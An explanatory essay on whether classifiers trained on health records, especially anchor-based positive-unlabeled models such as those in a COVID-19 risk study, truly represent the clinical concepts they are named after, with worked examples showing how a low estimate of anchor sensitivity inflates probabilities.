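# Whether classifiers learned from health records represent the clinical concepts they are named after

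## What a concept classifier is and what its name claims

A concept classifier is a statistical model that estimates, from a patient's health record, whether a clinical concept applies to that patient. Clinical concepts are conditions or states that clinicians have a name for, such as diabetes, fever, obesity or being an inpatient. Medical researchers more often call the model a phenotype classifier, and they call the work of building one computational phenotyping. *When algorithms infer gender* (Gronsbell, Thurston and colleagues, 2025) describes that work as inferring a characteristic from codes, prescriptions and notes when no field of the record gives it directly. Researchers use the classifier's estimates to pick patients for a study or as an input to another model, such as one that predicts who will become severely ill. In both cases the estimates are labelled with the concept's name,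 so a column headed "obesity" holds a model's estimates, and everyone who later uses the column relies on the heading.

A concept classifier's name can be wrong. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2022) conceded in *Learning Clinical Concepts for Predicting Risk of Progression to Severe COVID-19* that their obesity classifier might be marking patients who were only "obesity-like".

### What the record holds and what it lacks

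*Leveraging electronic health record data for endometriosis research* divides the data in an electronic health record into structured and unstructured. Structured data sit in fixed fields that a program can read: diagnosis codes from a standard list such as the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), laboratory values, weight and height. Unstructured data are mainly the notes that doctors and nurses type, along with images. *UK phenomics platform for developing and validating electronic health record phenotypes* notes that the records are fragmented, follow several coding systems and serve purposes other than research. Hospitals pay professional coders because their funding depends on the codes, but a general practitioner has no such help and may type only "asthma" into the diagnosis box.

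*Undercounting diagnoses in Australian general practice* (Canaway, Chidgey and colleagues, 2024) examined the diagnosis field, which accepts either a code or a short typed text, in the records of 456,125 patients at 84 practices in Victoria. Academic doctors reviewed the typed terms and kept those that clearly meant one of six chronic diseases. Of all the diagnoses found for these diseases, 26.4% had no code. The share was 36.7% for asthma but only 2.6% for type 2 diabetes, perhaps because a government payment scheme had for years encouraged practices to code diabetes accurately.

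That count covers only diseases that a doctor had recognised and recorded in the right field. Chronic kidney disease allows a stricter test, because routine blood and urine results show which patients meet the definition whether or not anyone has diagnosed them. In Germany, *The Underdiagnosis of Chronic Kidney Disease* found no recorded diagnosis for 53.1% of 113,996 such patients. The diagnosis was on record for 53.3% of the men and 42.7% of the women, and was much more likely to be recorded in patients who also had heart failure than in those with neither heart failure nor type 2 diabetes. In Japanese clinics, *First-time diagnosis and referral practices for individuals with CKD* found that 98.4% of people had no code for the disease 90 days after first meeting the criteria, and 96.9% still had none after a year. *Trends in the management and coding of chronic kidney disease in Spain*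 (Santamaría, Pimentel and colleagues, June 2026) still described the disease as easy to identify from laboratory data and under-recorded.

A missing code can mean that the patient is healthy, that the doctor typed the diagnosis as text, that another clinic holds the relevant part of the record, or that nobody has noticed the disease.

### Why researchers replace codes with learned concepts

One reason to train a concept classifier is to find patients whose diagnosis codes are missing. A patient without a diabetes code may still have a high blood glucose value, a metformin prescription and "DM2" in a note. *Assessing the Effect of Electronic Health Record Data Quality on Identifying Patients* tested several published definitions of type 2 diabetes by deleting diagnosis codes from records in steps of 10% and rerunning the definitions. Once all the codes were deleted, a definition that used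 only codes found no patients. Definitions that also used other data still found some, though one kept just 21% of its original group. Experts wrote those definitions as rules. A concept classifier does the same job with weights learned from data, so experts don't have to foresee every combination of evidence.

Researchers also want risk models that clinicians can understand. Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, observe that records consist of very granular entries, such as a code for the sedative lorazepam, while clinicians think in terms of concepts such as anxiety. A risk model that uses thousands of these entries is hard to follow and easy to misread. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that puts weight on insulin when the underlying risk factor is diabetes, which could lead a reader to think that insulin causes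 the risk. A model whose inputs are "diabetes" and "obesity" looks much safer to interpret. This is the appeal of concept bottleneck models, which predict an outcome only from such named concepts.

But the appeal depends on the names being accurate. Lage and Doshi-Velez warn that a classifier nobody can inspect may not capture what the user means by the concept, and that the user may then misunderstand the whole risk model. *RELEAP* (2026) likewise links the performance, interpretability and fairness of later risk predictions to the accuracy of the phenotypes they are based on.

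### From a record to a mark

A classifier assigns each patient to a group, here "has the concept" or "does not". Its inputs are covariates: age, a drug, a laboratory result, another diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues used logistic regression, a simple and common type of model. It gives each covariate a weight, adds up the weights of the covariates a patient has, together with a fixed starting value, and converts the sum s into a probability p between 0 and 1:

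p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose an obesity classifier has a starting value of −2, a weight of 1.5 for sleep apnea (repeated pauses in breathing during sleep) and a weight of 0.7 for a blood pressure drug. A patient with neither gets a probability of 0.12, a patient with sleep apnea alone 0.38, and a patient with both 0.55. The researcher picks a threshold to turn these probabilities into marks. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier marks only the patient with both.

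Now let a classifier of this kind, with more covariates, run over 1,000 invented patients whose true state is known.

| | Marked | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has obesity | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Does not have obesity | 50 | 650 | 700 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all patients who have the concept (300 of 1,000, or 30%). Recall is the share of patients with the concept whom the classifier marks (200 of 300, or 67%). Precision, which medical papers call positive predictive value, is the share of marked patients who have the concept (200 of 250, or 80%). Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. If the classifier marks 400 patients at a threshold of 0.3, and 260 of them have obesity, recall rises to 87% and precision drops to 65%.

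The arithmetic is easy once the rows of the table exist. Creating those rows takes the most work because somebody has to establish which patients really have obesity, usually by reviewing their records by hand.

### Four claims in one name

Anyone who labels such a classifier "obesity" makes four claims: that it marks the right patients, that it marks them on evidence of obesity, that its probabilities are correct, and that all of this will hold in other hospitals and years. A classifier is faithful to its concept if the first two claims are true. The four claims are easy to confuse because they are often true together, but some can be true when others are false.

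Suppose a hospital sends its patients with obesity, and almost nobody else, to a clinic on the fourth floor. A classifier that relies on fourth-floor appointments will mark the right patients, but on evidence unrelated to body weight, and it will fail if the clinic moves to another floor. A second classifier uses only recorded weight. Weight is strong evidence of obesity, but without height the classifier marks tall, heavy people who are not obese and misses short people who are.

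A classifier's probabilities can be wrong without changing which patients it marks. If the probabilities from the classifier in the table are correct and we halve both them and the threshold, it marks the same 250 patients, with the same recall and precision, but every probability is now wrong. The method that Halpern, Horng and colleagues (2016) describe in *Electronic medical record phenotyping using the anchor and learn framework* ends by multiplying the scores by a constant. They note that anyone who only wants to rank patients can skip that step, since it doesn't change the order. Conversely, a model that gives each of the 1,000 patients a probability of 0.3 is correct on average, since 30% of them have obesity, but at a threshold of 0.5 it marks no one. Wrong probabilities are acceptable in a study that only needs a list of patients, but not in a risk model that takes the probability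 itself as an input.

Suppose the classifier in the table is used at a clinic for young athletes where 5% of patients have obesity, and it still catches two thirds of those patients and wrongly marks one in fourteen of the rest. Among 1,000 athletes, it marks about 33 correctly and 68 wrongly. Precision falls from 80% to 33% although the model has not changed. In practice, the weights often also stop fitting the new site's data. Halpern and colleagues describe earlier learned classifiers as specific to one institution and often needing local retraining. But a classifier can also perform consistently across hospitals without representing the concept it is named after. If sleep apnea accompanies obesity to the same degree in ten hospitals, a classifier that relies on sleep apnea alone will perform equally in all ten, and in each it will miss the patients with obesity who don't have sleep apnea.

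Sleep apnea is a proxy covariate here because it is associated with the concept but isn't the concept itself. Of the four claims, the one about evidence is the hardest to define, because almost any symptom or treatment is a proxy to some degree, and someone has to decide which ones count. Lage and Doshi-Velez leave that decision to the user. In their example, a clinician would accept the entry "generalized anxiety" as part of the concept anxiety and reject "other insomnia", even where including insomnia would make the concept a better predictor of patient outcomes. A procedure that rewards only predictive usefulness will therefore learn concepts that no longer match their names.

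Such drift has occurred in American health systems, which have used models to find the patients with the greatest care needs. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) explain in *Measurement and Fairness* that many of these models predicted care costs instead. Patients with less access to care have lower costs at the same level of need. Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients who were comparably ill, so using predicted cost as a measure of need understated how much care they needed.

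Psychologists call this problem construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the attribute that its users say it measures. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. That correlation is all the support the test needs as a predictor of sweating. A claim that it measures proneness to anxiety needs further evidence to distinguish anxiety from other explanations, such as academic ambition. For Cronbach and Meehl, the question arises whenever no available criterion is "entirely adequate to define the quality to be measured", and a diagnosis code that misses half the patients is plainly inadequate. They also give the example of the thermometer, which began as a stand-in for the sense of touch and became more trustworthy than touch. A classifier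 learned from poor codes could likewise, in principle, become better than the codes. But people had further evidence for trusting the thermometer, such as steady melting points and a theory of heat, and a classifier would need comparable evidence. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) takes up the same question for algorithms trained on stand-in outcomes, and argues that tests of fairness do not directly address whether an algorithm predicts its intended construct.

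### Concepts with a yardstick and concepts without one

A classifier can mark the right patients only if there is a fact about who they are. For obesity there nearly always is. The usual criterion for adults is a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 30 or more. Kidney disease has a similar criterion. *Coded and uncoded chronic kidney disease* tells clinicians to search for patients who have two estimates of the kidneys' filtration rate below 60, at least 90 days apart, and no diagnosis code for the disease. Measurement still involves choices. Jacobs and Wallach note that measuring height requires decisions about shoes and about people who use wheelchairs, and that self-reported heights run too high, more so for men. A criterion also doesn't help with patients who haven't been measured. Early kidney disease usually shows only in a urine test, which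 many patients never have.

"Immunocompromised" has no such standard. Halpern and colleagues got their reference answers by asking emergency physicians to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the patient was currently immunocompromised, and counted a 4 or a 5 as yes. Another group of physicians might well have answered differently. *The DESTINIES Study* (Leston, Ordóñez-Mena and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of the population counted as immunosuppressed ranges from 2% to nearly 7%, depending on the criteria. The study recruited 64 specialists to decide which conditions should count, and required 75% agreement. The panel unanimously included organ transplants and agreed to remove HIV under drug treatment. The lack of a working spleen got 70% and remained contested.

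Riera‐Arnau, Luxi and colleagues (2026), in *Immunocompromised Status Definition in Observational Studies Using Electronic Health Records*, reviewed 56 studies and found that none had tried to identify all immunocompromised people. The studies most often used diagnosis codes for HIV and AIDS. Riera‐Arnau's team proposes a definition that relies heavily on immunosuppressive drugs, which Leston's team had left out because records describe prescriptions too poorly. Their list of conditions also includes a missing spleen. Immunocompromised status can change over time, so a leukemia patient in remission whose blood counts have recovered may no longer count as immunocompromised.

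The difficulty is greater for gender, which researchers also infer from records, because the best authority is the patient. Gronsbell and colleagues reviewed 20 algorithms that infer gender and found it often unclear whether the output represented identity, outward expression or medical transition. In one of the studies, more than half of the veterans with a relevant diagnosis code had not described themselves as transgender or gender diverse.

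Because of these differences, some of a classifier's outputs can't be scored as right or wrong until someone chooses a definition. An obesity classifier is wrong if it marks a patient whose body mass index is 24, but an "immunocompromised" classifier that marks a patient without a spleen is right by Riera‐Arnau's list and unresolved by Leston's.

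## How a diagnosis code is turned into a concept classifier

To learn to recognise diabetes, a model normally needs examples of patients with and without it. Health records rarely supply reliable examples of patients without a disease, because a missing code is weak evidence that a patient doesn't have it. The usual remedy is chart review, which *RELEAP* describes as slow, costly and impossible to scale up.

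Positive-unlabeled learning trains a classifier without confirmed negatives. It uses known positives, whose records contain near-certain evidence of the concept, and unlabeled patients, whose records lack that evidence but who may still have the concept. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, worked out the mathematics while looking for proteins that a specialised database had missed. Halpern and Sontag brought the approach to health records in 2014, in *Using Anchors to Estimate Clinical State without Labeled Data*. Halpern and colleagues extended it in 2016 under the name anchor-and-learn, and Zhou and colleagues used it to build the classifiers in their COVID-19 study.

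### The procedure

The method starts from an anchor, typically a diagnosis code. An anchor is a recorded item whose presence almost guarantees that the concept applies, but whose absence is only weak evidence against it. The procedure then has six steps.

1. A clinician chooses the anchor. For diabetes, Halpern's team used the diagnosis code and any diabetes drug on the list of medicines that the patient took before the visit. An anchor doesn't have to catch many patients. The phrase "from nursing home" reliably identifies a nursing home resident, although nurses can record the same fact in many other words.
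2. The researcher hides the anchor by deleting every mention of it from the covariates. Otherwise the model would predict the anchor from itself and ignore the rest of the record. When the anchor was a phrase in a note, Halpern's team also deleted the three words on either side of it, since neighbouring words can give a phrase away.
3. The researcher trains a logistic regression to predict the hidden anchor from the remaining covariates. Known positives count as 1 and everyone else counts as 0, including people who have the disease but not the code. For a patient with covariates x, the model produces a raw score g(x), which is the estimated probability that such a patient has the anchor.
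4. The researcher estimates the anchor sensitivity, written δ, which is the share of patients with the concept who have the anchor. The estimate is the average raw score of known positives whom the researcher kept out of the training data.
5. The researcher divides every raw score by δ to get the probability of the concept.
6. Patients who have the anchor get a probability of 1, whatever their score.

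Suppose δ is 0.5, and a patient without a diabetes code has high blood glucose and a raw score of 0.3. Dividing the score by δ gives a diabetes probability of 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier classifies this patient as diabetic, although the raw score was below the threshold.

The clinician has little to do, and every later step is automatic, so a hospital can build dozens of classifiers this way. Each hospital can also train its own version from the same anchors.

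### Why dividing by one number can work

The raw score is the probability that a patient has a diabetes code, but the researcher wants the probability that the patient has diabetes. The score can be converted into that probability under two conditions. The first is that almost everyone with the anchor, here the diabetes code, has the disease. The second is the random-labeling assumption, which says that among patients with the disease, having the code does not depend on the other covariates. If half of all people with diabetes have the code, then so do half of the young ones, half of the old ones, and half of those with kidney damage. Elkan and Noto call this assumption "selected completely at random".

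Given both conditions, the derivation is short:

p(anchor | x) = p(anchor and concept | x)

= p(concept | x) × p(anchor | concept, x)

= p(concept | x) × δ

The top line holds because the anchor never appears without the concept. The middle line is the ordinary rule for the probability of two things together. The random-labeling assumption then allows δ to replace p(anchor | concept, x), because the covariates make no difference to the chance of having the code. Dividing both sides by δ gives

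p(concept | x) = p(anchor | x) / δ

For example, suppose 60 of 100 patients with identical covariates have diabetes. If δ is 0.5, 30 of those 60 have the code, and a model that predicts the code correctly gives all 100 patients a score of 0.3. Dividing 0.3 by δ gives 0.6, the proportion who have diabetes.

No correct raw score can exceed δ, because even a patient who certainly has the disease has only a δ chance of having the code. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, point out that a threshold of 0.5 on the final probability is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5 × δ on the raw score. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) uses the term "naive classifier" for a model trained on the labels and applied without any such correction. If δ is 0.5, a naive classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would mark almost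 nobody as having the disease.

The derivation also assumes that the raw scores are correct probabilities. Elkan and Noto consider logistic regression good at producing these, even when its form doesn't quite fit the data. Other common models, such as decision trees, usually need a further correction.

The random-labeling assumption is doubtful for many diagnosis codes, and Zhou and colleagues concede that it is difficult to verify. *PUATE* (2025), which adapts positive-unlabeled learning to estimate treatment effects, notes that Elkan and Noto's estimator may be invalid without this assumption. But the method can fail badly even when the assumption holds exactly, because of how it estimates δ.

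### Why the estimate of δ is too low

δ is the number of patients with the code divided by the number with the disease. The number with the disease is unknown, so Elkan and Noto estimate δ from the scores of known positives. They reason that a known positive certainly has the concept, so p(concept | x) is 1 and the raw score, p(concept | x) × δ, must equal δ.

The 1 is wrong because the anchor, which is how we know for certain that a known positive has the concept, is hidden from the model. For example, a patient might have a diabetes code but otherwise have the record of a healthy 30-year-old. If 2% of all patients with a record like that have diabetes, a correct model gives this patient a raw score of 0.02 × δ, and this low score goes into the average that is supposed to equal δ.

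Under the random-labeling assumption, what the average really estimates is

average score of known positives = δ × (average of p(concept | x) among known positives)

The term in brackets equals 1 only if every known positive can be identified as positive with certainty from its covariates. Otherwise it is below 1, so the estimate of δ is too low, and dividing by that estimate inflates every probability by the same factor.

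dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data*, traced the error to this step. They show that the method underestimates δ, and so overestimates prevalence, whenever the classes overlap, meaning that people with and without the concept can have the same covariates. Bekker and Davis rank complete separation of the classes as the strongest of the assumptions that researchers make in order to estimate prevalence from such data. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Electronic Health Record Phenotyping with Internally Assessable Performance (PhIAP)*, gave the same warning about health records, and added that overlap can produce "probabilities" outside the range from 0 to 1.

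In Elkan and Noto's own tests, the estimated share of positives that were labeled was close to the true share. In a simulation with 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, they labeled 20% of the positives and got an estimate of 0.1928. In their protein test the true value was 0.876, and every estimate fell within 0.15% of it. However, most clinical concepts are harder to predict from the rest of a patient's record than a protein's membership in the database is from the text of its record. A model that they trained with all the true labels classified 96% of the protein records correctly.

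The inflation is worst when the covariates are least informative. If they carry no information about the concept, a correct model gives every patient the same raw score. The average score of the known positives is then that same number, so dividing each patient's score by that average gives everyone a probability of exactly 1, and the classifier marks every patient as positive.

### An example with three groups

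A less extreme example uses 1,000 invented patients, divided into three groups by their covariates. The anchor is never wrong, the random-labeling assumption holds, and δ is 0.5. The model is as good as it can be, so each group's raw score equals the share of its patients who have the anchor.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 300 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Have the concept | 80 | 120 | 60 | 260 |
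| Have the anchor | 40 | 60 | 30 | 130 |
| True probability of the concept | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Raw score | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.05 | |
| Raw score divided by the estimated δ | 1.76 | 0.88 | 0.22 | |

The estimated δ is the average raw score of the 130 known positives:

(40 × 0.40 + 60 × 0.20 + 30 × 0.05) / 130 = 0.227

That is 0.454 of the true value, and the ratio would be the same for any δ. All the probabilities are therefore 2.2 times their true values. Group A gets 1.76, which is impossible for a probability. Group B, where most patients don't have the concept, gets 0.88, which looks like a confident diagnosis.

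At a threshold of 0.5, the scores scaled with the estimated δ mark groups A and B. These groups contain 400 patients, or 40% of the total, and 200 of them have the concept, so precision is 50% and recall is 77%. With the true δ, the same threshold marks only group A, which is 10% of patients, with 80% precision and 31% recall. Step 6 then adds the known positives from the unmarked groups. After this step, the classifier with the estimated δ marks 430 patients, with 53% precision and 88% recall, and the one with the true δ marks 190 patients, with 89% precision and 65% recall.

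The researcher asked for patients who are more likely than not to have the concept, but got a group in which the chance is about even, including 300 people whose chance is 40%. Someone might prefer this more generous classifier, for instance to list patients to screen, but the researcher did not choose it. Dividing the share of patients with the anchor (13%) by the estimated δ also overstates the concept's prevalence, giving 57% when the truth is 26%.

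More data would not help, since the model in the example already fits perfectly. We would see the same raw scores of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05 if δ were 0.5 and prevalence 26%, if δ were 0.4 and prevalence 32.5%, or if every patient with the concept had the anchor and prevalence were 13%. Bekker and Davis describe the general problem that few labels may mean either that the condition is rare or that the labeling is poor, and that we cannot tell which from the data without a further assumption.

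The data rule out any δ below 0.4, because more than 100% of group A would then have the concept. The estimate of 0.227 is therefore impossible, as the figure of 1.76 shows. If the raw scores are accurate, a scaled score above 1 always means that the estimate of δ is too low. A program that cuts such scores off at 1 without reporting it removes the warning and leaves the error in all the other scores.

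Elkan and Noto also considered using the highest raw score instead of the average. In the example it gives 0.40, which is much closer to the truth, and it equals δ whenever some patients have covariates that make the concept certain. They preferred the average because the highest score in real data is unstable, since it depends on a single patient. According to dos Reis and colleagues, newer algorithms handle overlap better, and Zhang and colleagues estimate δ together with the model's weights by maximum likelihood. A researcher can also review the charts of a random sample of patients and count how many of those with the disease have the code. Zhang and colleagues note that for a rare disease, the sample has to be so large that the method no longer saves much work.

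Even the true δ leaves a smaller error in place. The formula gives the probability of the concept for everyone with covariates x, whether or not they have the anchor. Steps 5 and 6 apply it only to patients without the anchor, and for them the missing code is itself some evidence against the disease. In group A, 80 of the 100 patients have the concept, but 40 of those 80 are known positives. Of the 60 unlabeled patients in the group, 40 have the concept, which is 67% and not 80%. In group B the figure is 60 out of 240, or 25% and not 40%. Elkan and Noto derive the correct probability for an unlabeled patient:

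p(concept | x, no anchor) = ((1 − δ) / δ) × (g(x) / (1 − g(x)))

They use it to weight the unlabeled examples when they retrain a model. Halpern's and Zhou's procedures instead use g(x) / δ for unlabeled patients, which is somewhat too high unless the covariates determine whether the patient has the disease. The error is small when few patients with the disease have the code, because a missing code is then only weak evidence that a patient doesn't have the disease. The error grows as coding improves.

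### The emergency department test

Halpern and colleagues ran the largest early trial of the method at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. They used the records of all 273,174 emergency department visits between 2008 and 2013, and represented each visit with 21,103 yes-or-no covariates for age bands, drugs, ranges of laboratory values and words from the notes. A single emergency physician chose anchors for 42 concepts, spending about ten minutes on each. The concepts included diabetes, liver disease, nosebleeds and needlestick injuries among staff.

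The classifiers learned more than their anchors. In the diabetes classifier, the largest weights went to the abbreviation "DM" in the doctors' comments, blood glucose testing supplies, "DM2", a glucose reading above 266.5, and metformin. Nobody had given the model these abbreviations. The classifiers also relied on some less obvious covariates.

The team could test eight of the 42 concepts against the emergency physicians' own answers, which the software collected when a patient was about to leave. They kept the visits with these answers out of the training data and trained on 200,000 others. They trained a separate classifier for each of seven moments in the visit, from arrival to the end, using only what the record contained by that moment.

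The performance measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Concept | Physicians' answers | Share answering yes | AUC on arrival | AUC at end of visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | 62,589 | 21.3% | 0.89 | 0.91 |
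| Lives in a nursing home | 36,256 | 4.5% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Suspected heart problem | 17,258 | 6.8% | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Immunosuppressed | 12,857 | 4.0% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Pneumonia | 9,934 | 7.3% | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Septic shock | 6,867 | 2.0% | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Active cancer | 4,091 | 4.2% | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Taking anticoagulants | 1,082 | 4.7% | 0.83 | 0.94 |

These are good results for ten minutes of a physician's time. The classifiers also improve during the visit as information arrives. For example, the anticoagulant classifier gets much better between 30 and 60 minutes after the patient arrives, when staff have entered the patient's home medicines and the first laboratory results. For all eight concepts, notes and structured data worked better together than either did alone.

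Halpern's team also compared the anchor method with ordinary supervised learning on 5,000 patients whom physicians had labeled. Six concepts had enough labels for this comparison, and the anchor method performed better on all of them except nursing home residence. Its advantage was largest early in the visit, when the record has few obvious clues.

The comparison is uneven because the anchor classifiers had 40 times as many patients to learn from. At a rate of 2%, 5,000 labeled patients include only about 100 with septic shock, which is very few for a model with more than 21,000 covariates. The result shows that a large number of anchor labels can train a better classifier than a small number of physicians' answers, but not that anchors are as good as physicians' answers for the same number of patients. It also comes from only one hospital. The final classifier gives every patient with an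 anchor a score of 1, so the anchors themselves may account for part of each AUC.

### Why a high AUC does not vindicate the scaling

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing the scores of all unlabeled patients by the same number doesn't change their order, whether that number is correct, half the correct value or arbitrary. In the three-group example, the AUC is 0.78 for the raw scores, for the scores divided by the true δ, and for the scores that run up to 1.76. Halpern's team could have skipped estimating δ and reported nearly the same figures.

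The test therefore supports steps 1 to 3. For the eight concepts, a model trained to predict a hidden anchor ranks patients much as physicians would. Steps 4 and 5 remain untested. To test them, the team would have had to check whether physicians answered yes for about 60% of the patients with a predicted probability near 0.6.

A classifier can also have a high AUC but low precision when its concept is rare. For example, a septic shock classifier might catch 90% of cases and wrongly mark 8% of other visits, which is consistent with an AUC of about 0.97. If 20 of 1,000 visits were cases, it would mark 18 visits correctly and 78 wrongly, a precision of 19%.

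This may not matter much in an emergency department, where the staff can set the threshold by trial and raise it if a reminder appears too often, without ever looking at the probability. Zhou and colleagues had no physicians' answers to set a threshold by. They counted a patient as having a concept when the scaled probability exceeded 0.5, and they fed the same probabilities into their model of COVID-19 risk, so both their counts and the model's inputs depend on the estimate of δ.

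## What the classifiers marked in the COVID-19 study

Zhou and colleagues wanted to predict which people with a first positive COVID-19 test would become severely ill, meaning they would die, need a ventilator or enter intensive care. Clinicians could name the risk factors, but the records often lacked the codes for them. So before training a risk model, the researchers trained a concept classifier for each risk factor. They counted the patients each classifier added and published the counts for 14 concepts.

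### Patients, covariates and anchors

The records came from a large healthcare provider in Southwestern Pennsylvania and covered January 2020 to 12 January 2022. Of 171,009 people who took a COVID-19 test, 40,190 tested positive. The researchers excluded people who were already on a ventilator or had recently been in intensive care, which left 31,336 patients. Of these, 5,272 (16.8%) became severely ill.

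For each patient, the researchers collected data recorded up to the day of the positive test: age, sex, place of testing, laboratory values, drugs, vaccines, symptoms and past diagnoses. From tens of thousands of distinct items, they kept the top 20 of each type, or 50 for laboratory tests, and added 45 more after clinicians reviewed the list. They then dropped items that hardly varied between patients, which left 139 covariates. Zhou's classifiers therefore had far less information than Halpern's, which used more than 21,000 covariates, including the words of the notes.

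The researchers chose the concepts by asking several clinicians in the provider's network what they would look for when judging a patient's risk. Of the 21 resulting concepts, some are facts about the visit or the person (inpatient, outpatient, old age), some are symptoms (fever, cough, fatigue, shortness of breath, muscle pain), two are vaccinations, and the rest are diseases and other medical conditions, such as diabetes, obesity and being immunocompromised. Each concept had an anchor, which for diabetes could be a diagnosis code or the word "diabetes" in a note.

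The researchers used 70% of the patients from each three-month season for training and kept 30% for testing. The test set had about 9,400 patients, and all counts below refer to these patients.

### Known and new positives

Zhou and colleagues reported each classifier's recall and number of new positives. Recall is the share of known positives the classifier would have marked if the anchor had been hidden. New positives are patients without the anchor to whom the classifier gave a probability above 0.5. The last column of the table shows the number of new positives divided by the number of known positives.

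| Concept | Known positives | Recall | New positives | New per known positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient | 4,811 | 0.961 | 207 | 0.04 |
| Old age | 3,158 | 0.956 | 147 | 0.05 |
| Inpatient | 3,914 | 0.974 | 227 | 0.06 |
| Flu vaccination | 4,191 | 0.864 | 2,326 | 0.6 |
| Diabetes | 834 | 0.553 | 594 | 0.7 |
| COVID-19 vaccination | 1,884 | 0.739 | 2,128 | 1.1 |
| Shortness of breath | 1,005 | 0.767 | 1,518 | 1.5 |
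| Cough | 1,862 | 0.815 | 4,023 | 2.2 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) | 220 | 0.623 | 575 | 2.6 |
| Hyperglycemia (high blood sugar) | 171 | 0.737 | 496 | 2.9 |
| Fever | 1,021 | 0.826 | 4,171 | 4.1 |
| Fatigue | 602 | 0.694 | 2,947 | 4.9 |
| Obesity | 433 | 0.610 | 2,157 | 5.0 |
| Immunocompromised | 168 | 0.381 | 909 | 5.4 |

The classifiers added very few patients for the three concepts that hospitals record routinely, and several times the number of known positives for most of the symptoms and diseases. This is partly because a rare anchor makes the ratio of added patients to known positives large. But fever and shortness of breath have almost the same number of known positives, and the fever classifier added nearly three times as many patients as the shortness of breath classifier. High recall didn't keep additions low either. The fever classifier recovered 83% of its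 known positives, compared with 55% for the diabetes classifier, but added seven times as many patients.

The table leaves out seven concepts, including hypertension, because each was on record for fewer than 1.5% of patients. Hypertension is among the most common conditions in American adults, and more than a third of this cohort was 60 or older, so the anchor must have missed nearly everyone who had it. In these data, a missing anchor was evidently very weak evidence that a patient lacked the condition, and many of the new positives may well be correct.

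For old age, however, the 147 new positives are probably mistakes. The anchor covers 33.7% of the test set, and 34.4% of the whole cohort was 60 or older, so the anchor was presumably a recorded age of at least 60. Since every patient in the cohort has a recorded age, the new positives would be people under 60 whose records look like those of older patients. They would be "old-like", just as the authors worried that some patients were only "obesity-like", but here the recorded ages would be enough to check, without reading charts.

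Inpatient and outpatient status are a different case because the place of testing was missing for some people. About 650 patients in the test set had neither anchor. The two classifiers together produced 434 new positives, which probably came from this group, although some could be outpatients marked as inpatients or the reverse.

The high recall for these three concepts may also be partly due to related fields, since only a classifier's own anchor was excluded from its covariates. Inpatient status is easy to predict if the covariates still include outpatient status, and old age is easy to predict if they still include the younger age bands. No comparable field exists for obesity or a weakened immune system.

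The known positives and the people the classifiers marked made up 55% of the test set for fever and 63% for cough. These large numbers are less alarming because everyone in the test set had just tested positive for COVID-19. The researchers also counted only symptoms recorded within a day or so of the test, and staff could easily have failed to enter a cough in that time.

The COVID-19 vaccination count is harder to judge. Many Americans got the vaccine at pharmacies or public sites, so a provider's records would miss some vaccinations. But the cohort begins in January 2020, and almost nobody outside a clinical trial could get a vaccine before mid-December of that year. If the classifier marked a patient from before then as vaccinated, it was almost certainly wrong. The paper doesn't break down the 2,128 new positives by date, so the number of these errors is unknown.

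The immunocompromised classifier has the worst figures in the table. It missed 104 of the 168 known patients and marked 909 others. In total, 11.5% of the test set received the label, while the definitions that Leston's team compared classify between 2% and nearly 7% of the general population as immunocompromised. Some excess is expected, because people with COVID-19 at a hospital provider are sicker than the general population.

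### Two readings of the obesity figure

The paper uses the number 2,157 in two senses. The table and the results give it as the number of new positives. In the discussion, Zhou and colleagues write that obesity originally had 433 positives but that the classifier marks 2,157 patients, which sounds like a total.

The table defines its columns explicitly, so its reading is safer. On that reading, 2,590 patients, or 28% of the test set, received the obesity label, and five out of six of them had it only because of the classifier. If 2,157 instead counts everyone the classifier marked, it includes the 264 known positives that the classifier recovered. The classifier would then still have added 1,893 new positives, or 4.4 for each known one.

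### What the classifiers relied on

The authors put all the classifiers' weights on a website, with a diagram that traces each covariate through the concepts to the risk models. In the paper, they discuss a few of the strongest weights.

| Concept | Covariate | Weight | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old age | Flu vaccine given only to people of 65 and over | 3.31 | 27 |
| Inpatient | Shortness of breath, recorded at an outpatient visit | 3.23 | 25 |
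| Obesity | Sleep apnea | 0.96 | 2.6 |
| Shortness of breath | Dexamethasone, an anti-inflammatory steroid | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| Shortness of breath | Albuterol, an inhaled drug for lung conditions | 0.67 | 2.0 |

The last column shows the effect of each weight. In a logistic regression, a covariate with weight w multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by e^w. Here p is the raw score, so these are the odds of having the anchor. For a patient whose other covariates give a raw score of 5%, the vaccine raises the score to 59% in the old-age classifier, while sleep apnea raises it only to 12% in the obesity classifier.

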